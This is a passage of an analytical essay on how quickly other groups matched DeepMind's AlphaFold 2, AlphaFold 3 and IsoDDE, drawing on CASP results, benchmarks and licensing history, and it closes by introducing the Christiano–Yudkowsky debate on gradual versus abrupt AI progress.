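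The other two are more plausible. AlphaFold 2 had several parts that Baek's team did not know about, and some of them mattered considerably in DeepMind's own tests. One of these parts fed finished structures back into the program. Baek and her colleagues tried something similar by giving RoseTTAFold its own predictions as templates. Some of the resulting models were better, but the program could not reliably identify which ones. The team did this only when making predictions, whereas DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 to improve on its earlier output.

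RoseTTAFold's three-track network was more accurate than a two-track network with the same training data and similar attention layers, which is good evidence that the third track helped. AlphaFold 2 had no third track but was more accurate than both, so its lead came from other differences.

Baek attributed some of the difference to expertise, telling *Nature* that the laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. Jinbo Xu, whose group had introduced deep networks for contact prediction, thought DeepMind's engineers and computing power explained its success. Only six people developed RoseTTAFold's network, according to the paper's list of contributions. But the laboratory also had help from Microsoft, which Baek and colleagues thank for gifts of computing time and expertise.

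### Did RoseTTAFold hasten DeepMind's release?

Both papers came out on 15 July 2021, RoseTTAFold's in *Science* and AlphaFold 2's in *Nature*, and DeepMind released its code the same day. The order of events over the previous two months makes it less likely that an academic laboratory forced DeepMind to publish, although the shared date gave that impression.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | *Nature* receives DeepMind's paper |
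| 15 May | CAMEO starts testing RoseTTAFold |
| 7 June | *Science* receives the RoseTTAFold paper |
| 15 June | Baker's laboratory posts its preprint |
| 18 June | Hassabis announces on Twitter that a paper is under review and that open-source code will come with it |
| 7 July | *Science* accepts the RoseTTAFold paper |
| 12 July | *Nature* accepts DeepMind's paper |
| 15 July | Both papers appear, and DeepMind releases its code |

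DeepMind had submitted its paper five weeks before the preprint and four days before RoseTTAFold's first public test. It had also promised in December to publish its methods and provide access. In a statement to Fortune (2021), Hassabis described the release as a first step towards keeping that promise. A company has an obvious reason to say this, but the submission date supports his account, because the preprint can't have caused DeepMind to write a paper it had already submitted.

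RoseTTAFold may well have affected the timing of AlphaFold 2's release. Hassabis made his announcement three days after the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared, following months in which DeepMind had said little in public. *Nature* then published the AlphaFold 2 paper as an unedited manuscript three days after accepting it, when the usual wait is several weeks. Both DeepMind and the journal had good reason to hurry, because a free alternative was already in use and a rival paper was about to appear. If the AlphaFold 2 paper would otherwise have gone through normal editing, RoseTTAFold brought the release forward by perhaps a month.

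RoseTTAFold could also have influenced what DeepMind released. DeepMind could have kept its promise of access by offering a website where biologists submit sequences, without publishing any code. The date it submitted its paper to *Nature* does not show whether it had decided by then to publish the code. RoseTTAFold made keeping the code secret less valuable, because other groups could now build on a fairly similar system. This is a plausible motive, but there is no direct evidence that it changed DeepMind's plans.

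The release also ended the only test of how quickly rivals could catch up from an outline alone. In six and a half months, RoseTTAFold had closed 21 to 41% of the gap between the two automatic servers and AlphaFold 2. At that pace, it would have closed the rest between spring 2022 and summer 2023. The date could have been later, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, or earlier, because more groups would have joined in. Even summer 2023 is well before the estimate of 2025 to 2030 for a field without AlphaFold 2. This suggests that a half-hour explanation and the knowledge that the problem could be solved may have saved other groups years of work.

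## How did the gap close once the code was published?

Most groups closed the gap by using AlphaFold 2 itself. At CASP15 in 2022, the best of them were a few points more accurate than the unmodified program, but the 27 highest-ranked entries all used it in some form.

A group can catch up with a leader in three ways. Using the leader's model shows mainly that the leader was willing to share it. Retraining the model from the published description shows that the group has the skill, data and computing power to repeat the work. Only reaching the same accuracy with a different method shows that the group could manage without the leader's design.

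### What DeepMind released, and what it kept

On 15 July 2021 DeepMind published the code for making predictions, the trained weights and a supplement on its methods. couteiral, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, recalls that the supplement ran to 60 pages and described every method in detail. Anyone could now run AlphaFold 2 on a new protein, but DeepMind did not publish the training code, so a group that wanted to change the network's design and retrain it had to write its own from the supplement.

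DeepMind released the code under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use, but at first it allowed only non-commercial use of the weights. A drug company could therefore use the code but had to train its own weights. In January 2022 DeepMind switched the weights to a licence requiring only attribution. After that, the main reason to retrain AlphaFold 2 was to be able to modify it.

Within days of the code's release, according to couteiral, people on Twitter found that AlphaFold 2 could predict how two proteins fit together if they entered both sequences as one chain, with a large gap or a flexible linker between them. The network had learned to find coevolution between proteins, though DeepMind had trained it only on single chains. DeepMind soon released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version made for predicting how proteins fit together. It also opened a free database, which now holds nearly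 215 million predicted structures, so many biologists never had to run the program.

### The systems that followed

The table below lists six of the best-known systems from the first year. The last column gives their results at CASP15, where nobody knew the answers in advance. For comparison, unmodified AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 85.9 there and ranked 44th on that measure.

| System | Public from | Developer | Way of catching up | CASP15 result |
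|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColabFold | August 2021 | Academic researchers | Uses DeepMind's weights | Median 86.7, 24th |
| Uni-Fold | December 2021 | DP Technology | Retrained | Not in the ranking |
| OpenFold | June 2022 | AlQuraishi's group and partners | Retrained | 49th |
| HelixFold | July 2022 | Baidu | Retrained | Not in the ranking |
| OmegaFold | July 2022 | HeliXon | Language model, no alignment | Not in the ranking |
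| ESMFold | July 2022 | Meta | Language model, no alignment | Median 77.7, 83rd |

The medians come from *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023), and the places come from CASP's ranking of 132 groups by GDT_TS. ESMFold's median covers only 93 domains, while the other two cover 109. The developers of Uni-Fold, HelixFold and OmegaFold all reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 2's, but like RoseTTAFold's developers, they tested on structures that were already known, which is weaker evidence than a blind test.

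ColabFold changed AlphaFold 2 the least and probably reached the most people. It replaced the slow search for related sequences with a much faster one and ran in a web browser. Its median score at CASP15 was slightly higher than standard AlphaFold 2's, so the faster search did not make it less accurate.

OpenFold's results at CASP15 are the best blind test of whether outsiders could rebuild AlphaFold 2. If CASP's ranking ignores models that are worse than average, the two are almost tied, with total Z-scores of 31.6 for OpenFold and 33.5 for AlphaFold 2. If poor models count against a group, the totals are −1.1 and 19.8. Two points of that difference are a penalty for a domain OpenFold did not attempt, and the rest is because OpenFold had more models well below the average. Its average GDT_TS on 90 of the CASP15 domains was still less than a point below AlphaFold 2's. A university-led team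 had come very close to AlphaFold 2 from a written description, although it relied on DeepMind's weights for self-distillation.

### Why did models without alignments stay behind?

ESMFold and OmegaFold replace the search for related sequences with a protein language model, a network trained on millions of separate sequences to fill in hidden amino acids. AlphaFold 2 can find coevolution in an alignment of related sequences each time it makes a prediction. Without an alignment, a language model has to learn during training which amino acids change together.

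This makes prediction much faster, because the search for relatives usually takes longer than the prediction. Developers also hoped it would help with proteins that have few or no known relatives, for which an alignment is little use.

Simpkin and colleagues tested that hope by sorting the CASP15 targets by the depth of their alignments. For proteins with many relatives, the best language models were nearly as accurate as the systems that used alignments. The language models fell further behind on proteins with few relatives, probably because they also learn about a protein family from its members' sequences. If the databases contain only one sequence from a family, neither kind of system has much to learn from, but a system that uses alignments can still draw on the few relatives that a more careful search finds.

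The language models also placed side chains less accurately, even where they got the backbone right. ESMFold scored at least 90 on 20% of its domains, compared with 35% for standard AlphaFold 2. Even so, its predicted structures were good enough to help interpret the X-ray data for several CASP15 targets.

Meta's ESMFold also relied partly on DeepMind's work. It reused the part of AlphaFold 2 that builds the coordinates and mainly changed how the network gets its evolutionary information. If ESMFold had matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy, that would have shown that alignments were unnecessary, but not that Meta could have done without DeepMind's work.

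Its successor, ESMFold2, appeared in May 2026 with a new public atlas of predicted structures. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that the atlas greatly enlarges the known protein universe. This wider coverage does not show whether the predictions are as accurate as those made from alignments.

General-purpose AI systems seem to depend on the same evidence. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents, which write and run their own programs, could predict structures within a fixed time. They did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

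### CASP15: everyone has AlphaFold 2

DeepMind did not enter CASP15. To provide a baseline, Arne Elofsson's group in Sweden ran every target through a standard installation of AlphaFold 2. The group used version 2.2, according to *NBIS-AF2-standard and NBIS-AF2-multimer*, the published dataset of those runs.

At CASP15 in 2022, no group stood out as AlphaFold 2 had at CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's average Z-score at CASP14 was 2.65, and the runner-up's was 0.99. At CASP15, the two groups with the highest totals both averaged 0.77.

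| Entry at CASP15 | Median GDT_TS | Domains scoring at least 90 | Domains with the wrong fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | 89.7 | 50% | 6 of 107 |
| Yang | 89.3 | 47% | 3 of 108 |
| UM-TBM | 87.4 | 42% | 4 of 109 |
| ColabFold | 86.7 | 39% | 16 of 109 |
| Standard AlphaFold 2 | 85.9 | 35% | 16 of 109 |

PEZYFoldings, which came first by the assessors' formula, had a median score 3.8 points higher than standard AlphaFold 2. The difference was larger on the hardest proteins. Standard AlphaFold 2 got the overall fold wrong (a GDT_TS below 45) for 16 domains, compared with only three for the Yang group.

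The leaders gained this margin mostly by changing what went into AlphaFold 2 and what they did with its output. *Improving Protein Structure Prediction with Extended Sequence Similarity Searches and Deep-Learning-Based Refinement* describes this as a deliberate strategy for the PEZYFoldings entry. PEZYFoldings assumed that AlphaFold 2 was the best tool available, so it collected more related sequences for it and added a step to refine its models. The refinement helped only a little.

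Extra sequences could greatly improve a model. Target T1130, a protein from an aphid, had no relatives in the main public databases. A few groups still modelled it well, apparently because they found related sequences in a paper's supplement or in databases that the others had not searched. This took persistence but no advance in machine learning. Simpkin and colleagues suggest that a single shared database would make it easier to compare the methods themselves.

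The other common method was to run AlphaFold 2 many times. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues' overview of CASP15, the most successful groups used more random starting points, recycled the structure more often, and switched off parts of the network at random to get more varied models. If a single run had a 10% chance of finding the right fold, five independent runs would have a 41% chance of finding it at least once, and 100 runs would be almost certain to. The group then has to recognise the right model, which it can usually do with AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores. For about a third of the targets, the improved methods raised the GDT_TS by 10% or more.

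Some groups combined AlphaFold 2 with older academic programs. UM-TBM used its predictions to guide simulations in I-TASSER, and Yang-Server chose between AlphaFold 2's models and those of a descendant of trRosetta. Both were automatic servers that finished in the top three, ahead of almost all the human teams.

It is less clear that these groups had overtaken DeepMind. Kryshtafovych and colleagues asked the company about the weak baseline, and DeepMind ran the targets itself. Its unpublished results were very similar to the best model from any group on each target, which no single group achieved. These results are weak evidence because DeepMind produced them outside the official test, but the unmodified public program's results probably understate what DeepMind could do in 2022.

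The margin made little difference to many biologists. Simpkin and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they fitted the original X-ray data for 17 targets, and a ColabFold entry came first. The bigger advance at CASP15 was in protein complexes, where the share of targets with high-quality models rose from less than 10% to more than 60%. Groups made most of that gain with versions of AlphaFold 2 as well.

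### CASP16: why a ceiling makes groups look equal

Accuracy on single proteins hardly changed at CASP16 in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, compared the best model from any group for each target over three rounds. They found a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none after that, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out in the meantime. They believe most predictions now agree with the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise see barely any room to improve predictions of the backbone.

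A simple calculation shows why scores bunch together near this limit. If errors in the model and errors in the measured structure are independent, the distance between them is roughly

d = √(m² + e²)

where m is the model's typical error and e is the experiment's. Take e as 0.6 Å, in the middle of the range that Read gave for careful experiments on the same protein. A group that halves its error from 4 to 2 Å reduces d from 4.0 to 2.1 Å, and everyone can see the improvement. A group that halves its error from 0.6 to 0.3 Å reduces d only from 0.85 to 0.67 Å. A perfect model would still appear to be 0.6 Å off.

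Small differences then decide the ranking. These are some of the average scores in CASP's *groups analysis* for CASP16:

| Entry at CASP16 | Average GDT_TS | Domains | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang-Server | 87.6 | 84 | 1st |
| AlphaFold 3 server | 86.3 | 83 | 26th |
| PEZYFoldings | 84.0 | 83 | 35th |
| ColabFold baseline | 84.0 | 69 | 42nd |

PEZYFoldings, which ranked first by the assessors' formula in 2022, came 35th on this list but was only 3.6 points behind the leader. At CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had been 18 points ahead of the best of its rivals' models on difficult targets. The ColabFold average is not fully comparable with the others because it leaves out 15 of the domains.

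The remaining differences are mostly in the predictions that fail. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that ColabFold and the AlphaFold 3 server had about the same median score at CASP16, but ColabFold scored more than 10 points lower on seven of the 54 units they compared. Seven drops of 10 points would lower the average over 54 units by 1.3 points but might not change the median. The 2021 model would therefore look as good as the 2024 one if only the medians were compared.

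Large proteins are now the main source of weak results. Proteins with at least 500 residues supplied 18 of the 21 units on which no group reached a score of 90. But *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors did not miss the overall fold of any unit.

The ceiling on CASP scores limits what we can conclude from how quickly other groups caught up. By 2024 dozens of groups had similar scores on single proteins, which is good evidence that they could all produce models accurate enough for most purposes. But their systems may not have been equally good, because CASP could hardly have detected it if one laboratory had halved its remaining error on ordinary proteins.

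### CASP17 and the cost of keeping score

The organisers responded by changing the test. CASP (2026) describes the results of the previous round as a "performance plateau" and limits the protein category in CASP17 to difficult cases, such as membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives, and proteins or complexes of more than 1,000 amino acids. This should separate the groups better, but it will make the average scores hard to compare with those of earlier rounds.

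The results came out at the end of November 2026, at a conference in Rome. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first on single proteins, both overall and for the accuracy of the whole structure. The team's program, EnsembleFold, collects extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and chooses among their models. This is close to what the leaders did at CASP15. The story's source is the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team. It gives no scores and does not name the engines, so it is not evidence that anyone has moved beyond AlphaFold.

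CASP17 nearly did not take place because CASP's funding was running out in mid-2025. CASP had long depended on grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences. That July boboviz (2025), a user of the Baker laboratory's message board, copied a report from the news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift, enough to support CASP for about 12 months. Moult told STAT about the gift but not its amount. The round went ahead, and CASP counted 269 registered groups.

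The gift kept CASP running but made it partly dependent on a company whose systems it evaluates. Jumper also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, as do Baker and Jones. The assessors still judge the models blind, so there is little reason to doubt the scores. But the gift covers only one year and does not secure the next round. Without CASP, there would be no well-established blind test of whether one laboratory had pulled ahead again.

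### How long did catching up take?

The times below run from 30 November 2020, when DeepMind's result became public. For CASP15, they run to December 2022, when its results came out, although the groups had made their predictions that spring and summer.

| Way of catching up | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Using DeepMind's model | Code and weights released, July 2021 | 7.5 months |
| Retraining from the description | Uni-Fold, in its developers' own tests | About 12 months |
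| Retraining from the description | OpenFold, later tested at CASP15 | About 19 months |
| A separate system built on similar principles | Baker's group at CASP15 | 24 months |
| Predicting without alignments | Not achieved at CASP15 | More than 24 months |

Baker's group had the best entry at CASP15 that did not use AlphaFold 2. It came 28th by the assessors' formula, which also counts side chains and confidence estimates, but 13th by GDT_TS, well above standard AlphaFold 2 in 44th place. The comparison favours Baker's group, because it entered as a human team and the standard AlphaFold 2 entry was a single automatic run. The group's own server came 81st. Simpkin and colleagues say the group used RoseTTAFold2, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it used the first version. Both versions followed principles that DeepMind had made public, so the entry falls between retraining and a truly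 different method.

The 7.5 months depended on when DeepMind chose to publish, so they don't measure its rivals' ability. The retraining times are a better measure, but they include the months before anyone outside DeepMind had a full description to work from. Counted from publication in July 2021, Uni-Fold took about five months and OpenFold about eleven. Both teams had to write the training code themselves. OpenFold's eleven months is close to the year academics needed to match AlphaFold 1.

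## Did AlphaFold 3 keep its lead longer?

Rivals matched AlphaFold 3 on the best-known test of drug binding about four months after its publication in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead of the openly available models on antibodies for about two years.

AlphaFold 3 is a useful comparison because it came from the same company and gave rivals less to copy. Unlike with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind at first released only a detailed description of the method, without code or weights. In February 2026 its spin-off Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, and this time kept most of the method secret.

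### What DeepMind held back

AlphaFold 2 predicts only the structures of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules that bind to them (ligands), including many drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in pseudocode, an outline of each step that a programmer still has to turn into working software.

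Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, which allowed ten predictions a day and no commercial work. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the server did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody could check one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. One signatory, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

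*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024), saying the journal sometimes accepts papers without code after weighing matters such as biosecurity. According to a *Nature* story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind said the server balanced access for researchers against its business interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

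After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model to academics within six months. The code came out on 11 November 2024 (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). DeepMind approved each request for the weights individually and allowed only non-commercial use, so drug companies still could not run AlphaFold 3 themselves.

### How diffusion replaced the structure module

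AlphaFold 2 represents each amino acid as a rigid triangle, which doesn't work for drug molecules because their atoms can be arranged in almost any way. AlphaFold 3 instead predicts the position of every atom directly, using diffusion, a method best known from image generators.

During training, the program shifts the atoms of a known structure by random amounts, and the network learns to recover their true positions:

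x_noisy = x + σε

Here x is the true position, ε a random number and σ the noise level. When σ is small, the network has to learn correct bond lengths and angles. When σ is large, it has to learn the overall shape. To predict a new structure, the program starts with randomly placed atoms and lowers the noise level step by step. In its simplest form, each step is

x_new = x̂ + (σ_new / σ_old) × (x_old − x̂)

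where x̂ is the network's current estimate of the finished structure. If an atom is 20 Å from its estimated position and the noise level falls from 16 to 8 Å, the atom moves halfway there. The network then makes a new estimate from the less noisy structure.

Each run starts from different noise and can end in a different structure, so users usually make several predictions and keep the one with the highest confidence score. The method also tends to produce ordered structure in parts of a protein that have none. DeepMind reduced this error by adding AlphaFold-Multimer predictions to the training data, since those predictions show such parts as long, loose loops.

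The rest of the network is a simplified AlphaFold 2. It processes the alignment of related sequences in only four blocks, then discards it and refines the table of pairs in 48 more. It has no invariant point attention, which had turned out to contribute little to AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold 3 still depends on the alignment. Abramson and colleagues found that its accuracy falls for proteins with few relatives, much as AlphaFold-Multimer's does.

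### How large was the lead?

The main test of ligand prediction was PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures of proteins with ligands. A prediction succeeds if the ligand's RMSD is below 2 Å after the predicted and known pockets are aligned. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 76%. The P values that Abramson and colleagues report imply success rates of about 52% for Vina, a standard docking program, and about 42% for RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the Baker laboratory's own system for mixed complexes. Vina had an unfair advantage because it started from the protein's solved structure.

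CASP16 provided a blind test later in 2024. Drug companies supplied 228 unpublished complexes, and the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 on them for comparison. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that it comfortably beat every group that entered. They consider an error of 1 Å a realistic limit for a chemist choosing the next compound to make. AlphaFold 3's median error was just over that, so about half its predictions were good enough. The complexes were fairly easy to predict, since the proteins were well-known drug targets with related complexes already in the PDB.

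In other categories AlphaFold 3 had little or no lead. On protein complexes, as on single proteins, it was modestly better than AlphaFold 2 and slightly behind the best CASP16 group. On RNA it did worse than the best group, which combined AlphaFold 3 with a traditional physics-based method. Its substantial leads were therefore mainly on ligands and on antibodies bound to their targets. Predicting antibodies also took a lot of computation, because accuracy kept improving up to 1,000 runs per complex.

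### Rebuilding it from pseudocode

Wankowicz and colleagues had warned that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. The first rebuilt systems appeared that summer and autumn.

| System | First public | Developer | What it released | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 | Baidu | Code and weights, non-commercial | Baidu |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Chai Discovery | Weights and prediction code | Venture investors and OpenAI |
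| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | MIT | Weights, all code and data | Public grants, a charity, Genesis Therapeutics |
| Protenix | By January 2025 | ByteDance | Code and weights | ByteDance |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | AlQuraishi's group and partners | Code and weights, later all training data | Drug and technology companies, a US national laboratory |

Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a 77% success rate on PoseBusters after "a few months of intense work". That is one percentage point above AlphaFold 3, a difference of about four structures out of 428, which could easily be chance. couteiral recalls that the company did not release the model's weights at first, but the abstract of its October 2024 preprint, copied on PREreview, says they are available for non-commercial use. The company's website now lists a licence that allows commercial use, so the company seems to have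 relaxed its terms.

Boltz-1 was free for anyone to use, including drug companies. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* says the team built it because AlphaFold 3 was limited to academic research. *Boltz-1*, by Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, reports that they trained the model for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, compared with nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples for AlphaFold 3. They used less than a quarter as many examples, and credit part of the reduction to their own improvements. They also changed several steps in the published algorithm, and suspected that some of the differences were due to mistakes in DeepMind's description.

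The MIT team asked DeepMind for AlphaFold 3's weights but had not received them when it wrote its paper, so it compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1 instead. It found the two about equal and described Boltz-1 as reaching AlphaFold 3's accuracy, a claim that depended on Chai Discovery's own comparison of Chai-1 with AlphaFold 3. The open letter had warned that nobody could fully validate a copy without access to the original.

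OpenFold3 took much longer. AlQuraishi's group started from the pseudocode soon after publication, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, but released its first preview only after 17 months. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* lists several errors in that preview, including one in which the program multiplied two chains' identification numbers instead of checking whether they matched. The team trained the corrected version on 256 NVIDIA H100 processors. According to its developers, it is the only rebuilt system near AlphaFold 3's accuracy that outsiders can retrain from scratch with the original data.

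Drug companies had another reason to support an open version, which was that they could train it on their own private structures. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five of them are doing this with OpenFold3, through a shared platform that keeps each company's data secret.

### Were the copies "90% there"?

couteiral writes that within a year several models were "90% there", though AlphaFold 3 kept a lead in overall accuracy. On PoseBusters this is too cautious, because Chai-1 had closed the whole gap between Vina and AlphaFold 3 in four months. The judgement also seems fair for proteins. The OpenFold3 Team compared five rebuilt models with AlphaFold 3 on several types of molecule and found that OpenFold3 and ByteDance's updated Protenix mostly matched it to within statistical error.

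AlphaFold 3 was still the best model overall on a harder set of ligands. OpenFold3 remained behind partly because it often produced a good structure for a complex but ranked a worse one first.

Antibodies are the clearest exception. Isomorphic Labs tested three systems on 334 antibody complexes and counted the highly accurate predictions. IsoDDE had 2.3 times as many as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the MIT team's model of June 2025. AlphaFold 3 therefore had about 8.6 times as many as Boltz-2 (19.8 / 2.3), more than a year after AlphaFold 3 was published. The company was testing a competitor's model, and a strict threshold exaggerates differences between models that rarely reach it. Even so, a rival that was 90% of the way to matching AlphaFold 3 should have done better.

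Open models seem to have caught up with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies in 2026. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives success rates on two sets of antibody complexes, the second containing structures unlike those in the training data.

| Model | First set | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |

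The new models lead AlphaFold 3 by 19 to 28 points on the first set. On the stricter set, two lead by about 4 or 5 points and Protenix-v2 is slightly behind. Much of the larger lead may therefore come from newer training structures that resemble the test cases. A version of OpenDDE made for antibodies does better on the stricter set, at 68.2%. Tamarind Bio sells access to these models and took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications, so the small leads on the stricter set show that the models have roughly caught up but not that they are clearly better.

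### A ligand with no binding site

A high score on ligands doesn't prove that a model has learned what holds a ligand in place. couteiral describes a test on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. The researchers removed the side chains that hold ATP in place by replacing every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still put ATP in the same place.

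Instead of glycine, the researchers then used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring would fill the site. The models still put ATP there, although its atoms now overlapped with the protein's. This result is stronger because in the glycine test a model had to put ATP somewhere, and the empty site might have been no worse than anywhere else. Atoms cannot overlap, so a model that had learned this would have moved the ligand.

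The models probably recognised CDK2 from the rest of its sequence and placed ATP where it sits in similar proteins. This approach can score well on PoseBusters, because its developers did not remove proteins that resemble those in the training data. Memorised binding sites are useful to drug designers working on a familiar protein, but much less so for a new one.

RoseTTAFold All-Atom had scored far below AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, yet both made the same mistake, so AlphaFold 3's higher score did not mean it better captured why ligands bind. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 had caught up with AlphaFold 3 in accuracy, but they also shared its weakness. A test on one altered enzyme can't show how often such mistakes occur, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark on which models of this type did much worse on new kinds of complexes.

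### IsoDDE and the harder cases

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the protein-ligand complexes in the Runs N' Poses benchmark that are least similar to known structures. IsoDDE also predicts how strongly a drug binds, a task on which groups at CASP16 had done poorly. The company reports that IsoDDE beat all other deep-learning methods on three sets of known binding strengths and could beat slower physics-based calculations. One set came from CASP16, but its answers were already public, so this was not a blind test.

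Isomorphic Labs published these results in a 27-page report that explains little about how IsoDDE works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, calls its models "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributes the gains to computing power, data and algorithms together. The company has no plans to reveal more.

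Outsiders disagree about how large an advance IsoDDE is and what produced it. AlQuraishi called it an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and thought its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules pointed to a new method. couteiral, who considers it closer to "AlphaFold 3.5", suspects that private data and a large staff of computational chemists may account for much of the gain. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to other companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, doubts that private data mattered much, because Corso's team was making gains with public data. They can't settle this without knowing what Isomorphic trained on.

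No rival is known to have matched IsoDDE in the ten months since. Tamarind Bio's comparison doesn't include IsoDDE, and outsiders can't run it. A competitor could test its own model on the same public benchmarks, but even a higher score would be hard to interpret, because IsoDDE's training data might have included structures similar to the test cases.

### Did secrecy slow the others down?

Rivals' progress depended on how much they knew about the method, but withholding the code did not noticeably delay the first copies.

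| Leader | What rivals had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 before July 2021 | A half-hour talk | RoseTTAFold closed 21 to 41% of the gap between servers in 6.5 months |
| AlphaFold 2 after July 2021 | Full description, prediction code and weights | Retrained versions in 5 to 11 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Full description and a limited server | Equal on PoseBusters in 4 months, roughly equal on antibodies in 2 years |
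| IsoDDE | Results and a few hints | No known match in 10 months |

Chai Discovery took about four months to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from pseudocode, while Uni-Fold's developers took five to retrain AlphaFold 2 with its code available. By 2024 rivals had experience, money and software that they had lacked in 2021, so the comparison does not show that code is useless. DeepMind's openness about AlphaFold 2 had made its successor easier to copy. Boltz-1, for instance, used ColabFold's fast sequence search and about 270,000 predicted structures from the OpenFold project.

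AlQuraishi's group rebuilt both models, so its timings give a fairer comparison. After each model's publication, the group took 11 months to rebuild AlphaFold 2 and 17 months to release a first, flawed preview of its version of AlphaFold 3. The missing code for AlphaFold 3 probably explains some of the difference, but AlphaFold 3 also covers many more kinds of molecule.

The restrictions may even have encouraged rivals. Drug companies could use AlphaFold 2's weights, but AlphaFold 3's terms did not let them use the newer model's. This gave them a reason to want a replacement, and they had the money to pay for one.

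Investors have put far more money into the field since then. Isomorphic Labs announced its latest round, of $2.1 billion, in May 2026, after raising $600 million earlier (AAP, *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*). couteiral also reports $1 billion for Xaira, in which David Baker is involved, and about $400 million for Chai Discovery. Rivals can therefore afford many more experiments than academic groups could in 2020. They also have less reason to publish, because their investors expect drugs.

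couteiral predicts that this secrecy will slow progress, as it did when academic groups kept their ideas to themselves between CASP rounds. Biotechnology companies can often stop departing employees from joining a competitor, so their methods may spread more slowly than those of language-model developers. But couteiral's own account of antibody design partly contradicts this. Nabla Bio, Latent Labs, Chai Discovery and Xaira all reported within a few months of one another that they could design new antibodies, without having shared their methods. couteiral thinks AlphaFold 3's published design probably helped them. If so, the companies could keep their own work secret and still advance together because DeepMind had described its method, and IsoDDE gives them no such starting point.

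## Does the case count against the view that AI advances gradually?

AlphaFold 2 counts against the idea that a leader in AI always has a close rival. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI will change the world gradually or abruptly, because the jump was on a single task and its measured effects on biology have built up over several years.

### The two forecasts

In September 2021, two months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length online about the pace of AI progress. Both work on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

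Christiano expects AI to become more useful gradually. He argues that before anyone builds a system that can do something very important, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one that does almost the same thing, because the worse version is easier to build and many groups compete for the rewards. He therefore forecasts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He put the chance of being wrong about this at around 30%.

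Yudkowsky expects AI to have fairly modest economic effects, partly because regulation delays new products, until some system crosses a threshold and everything changes at once. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 more on average but grows without limit if it triggers 1.001. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but thinks a system with 95% of the technology can have much less than 10% of the effect.

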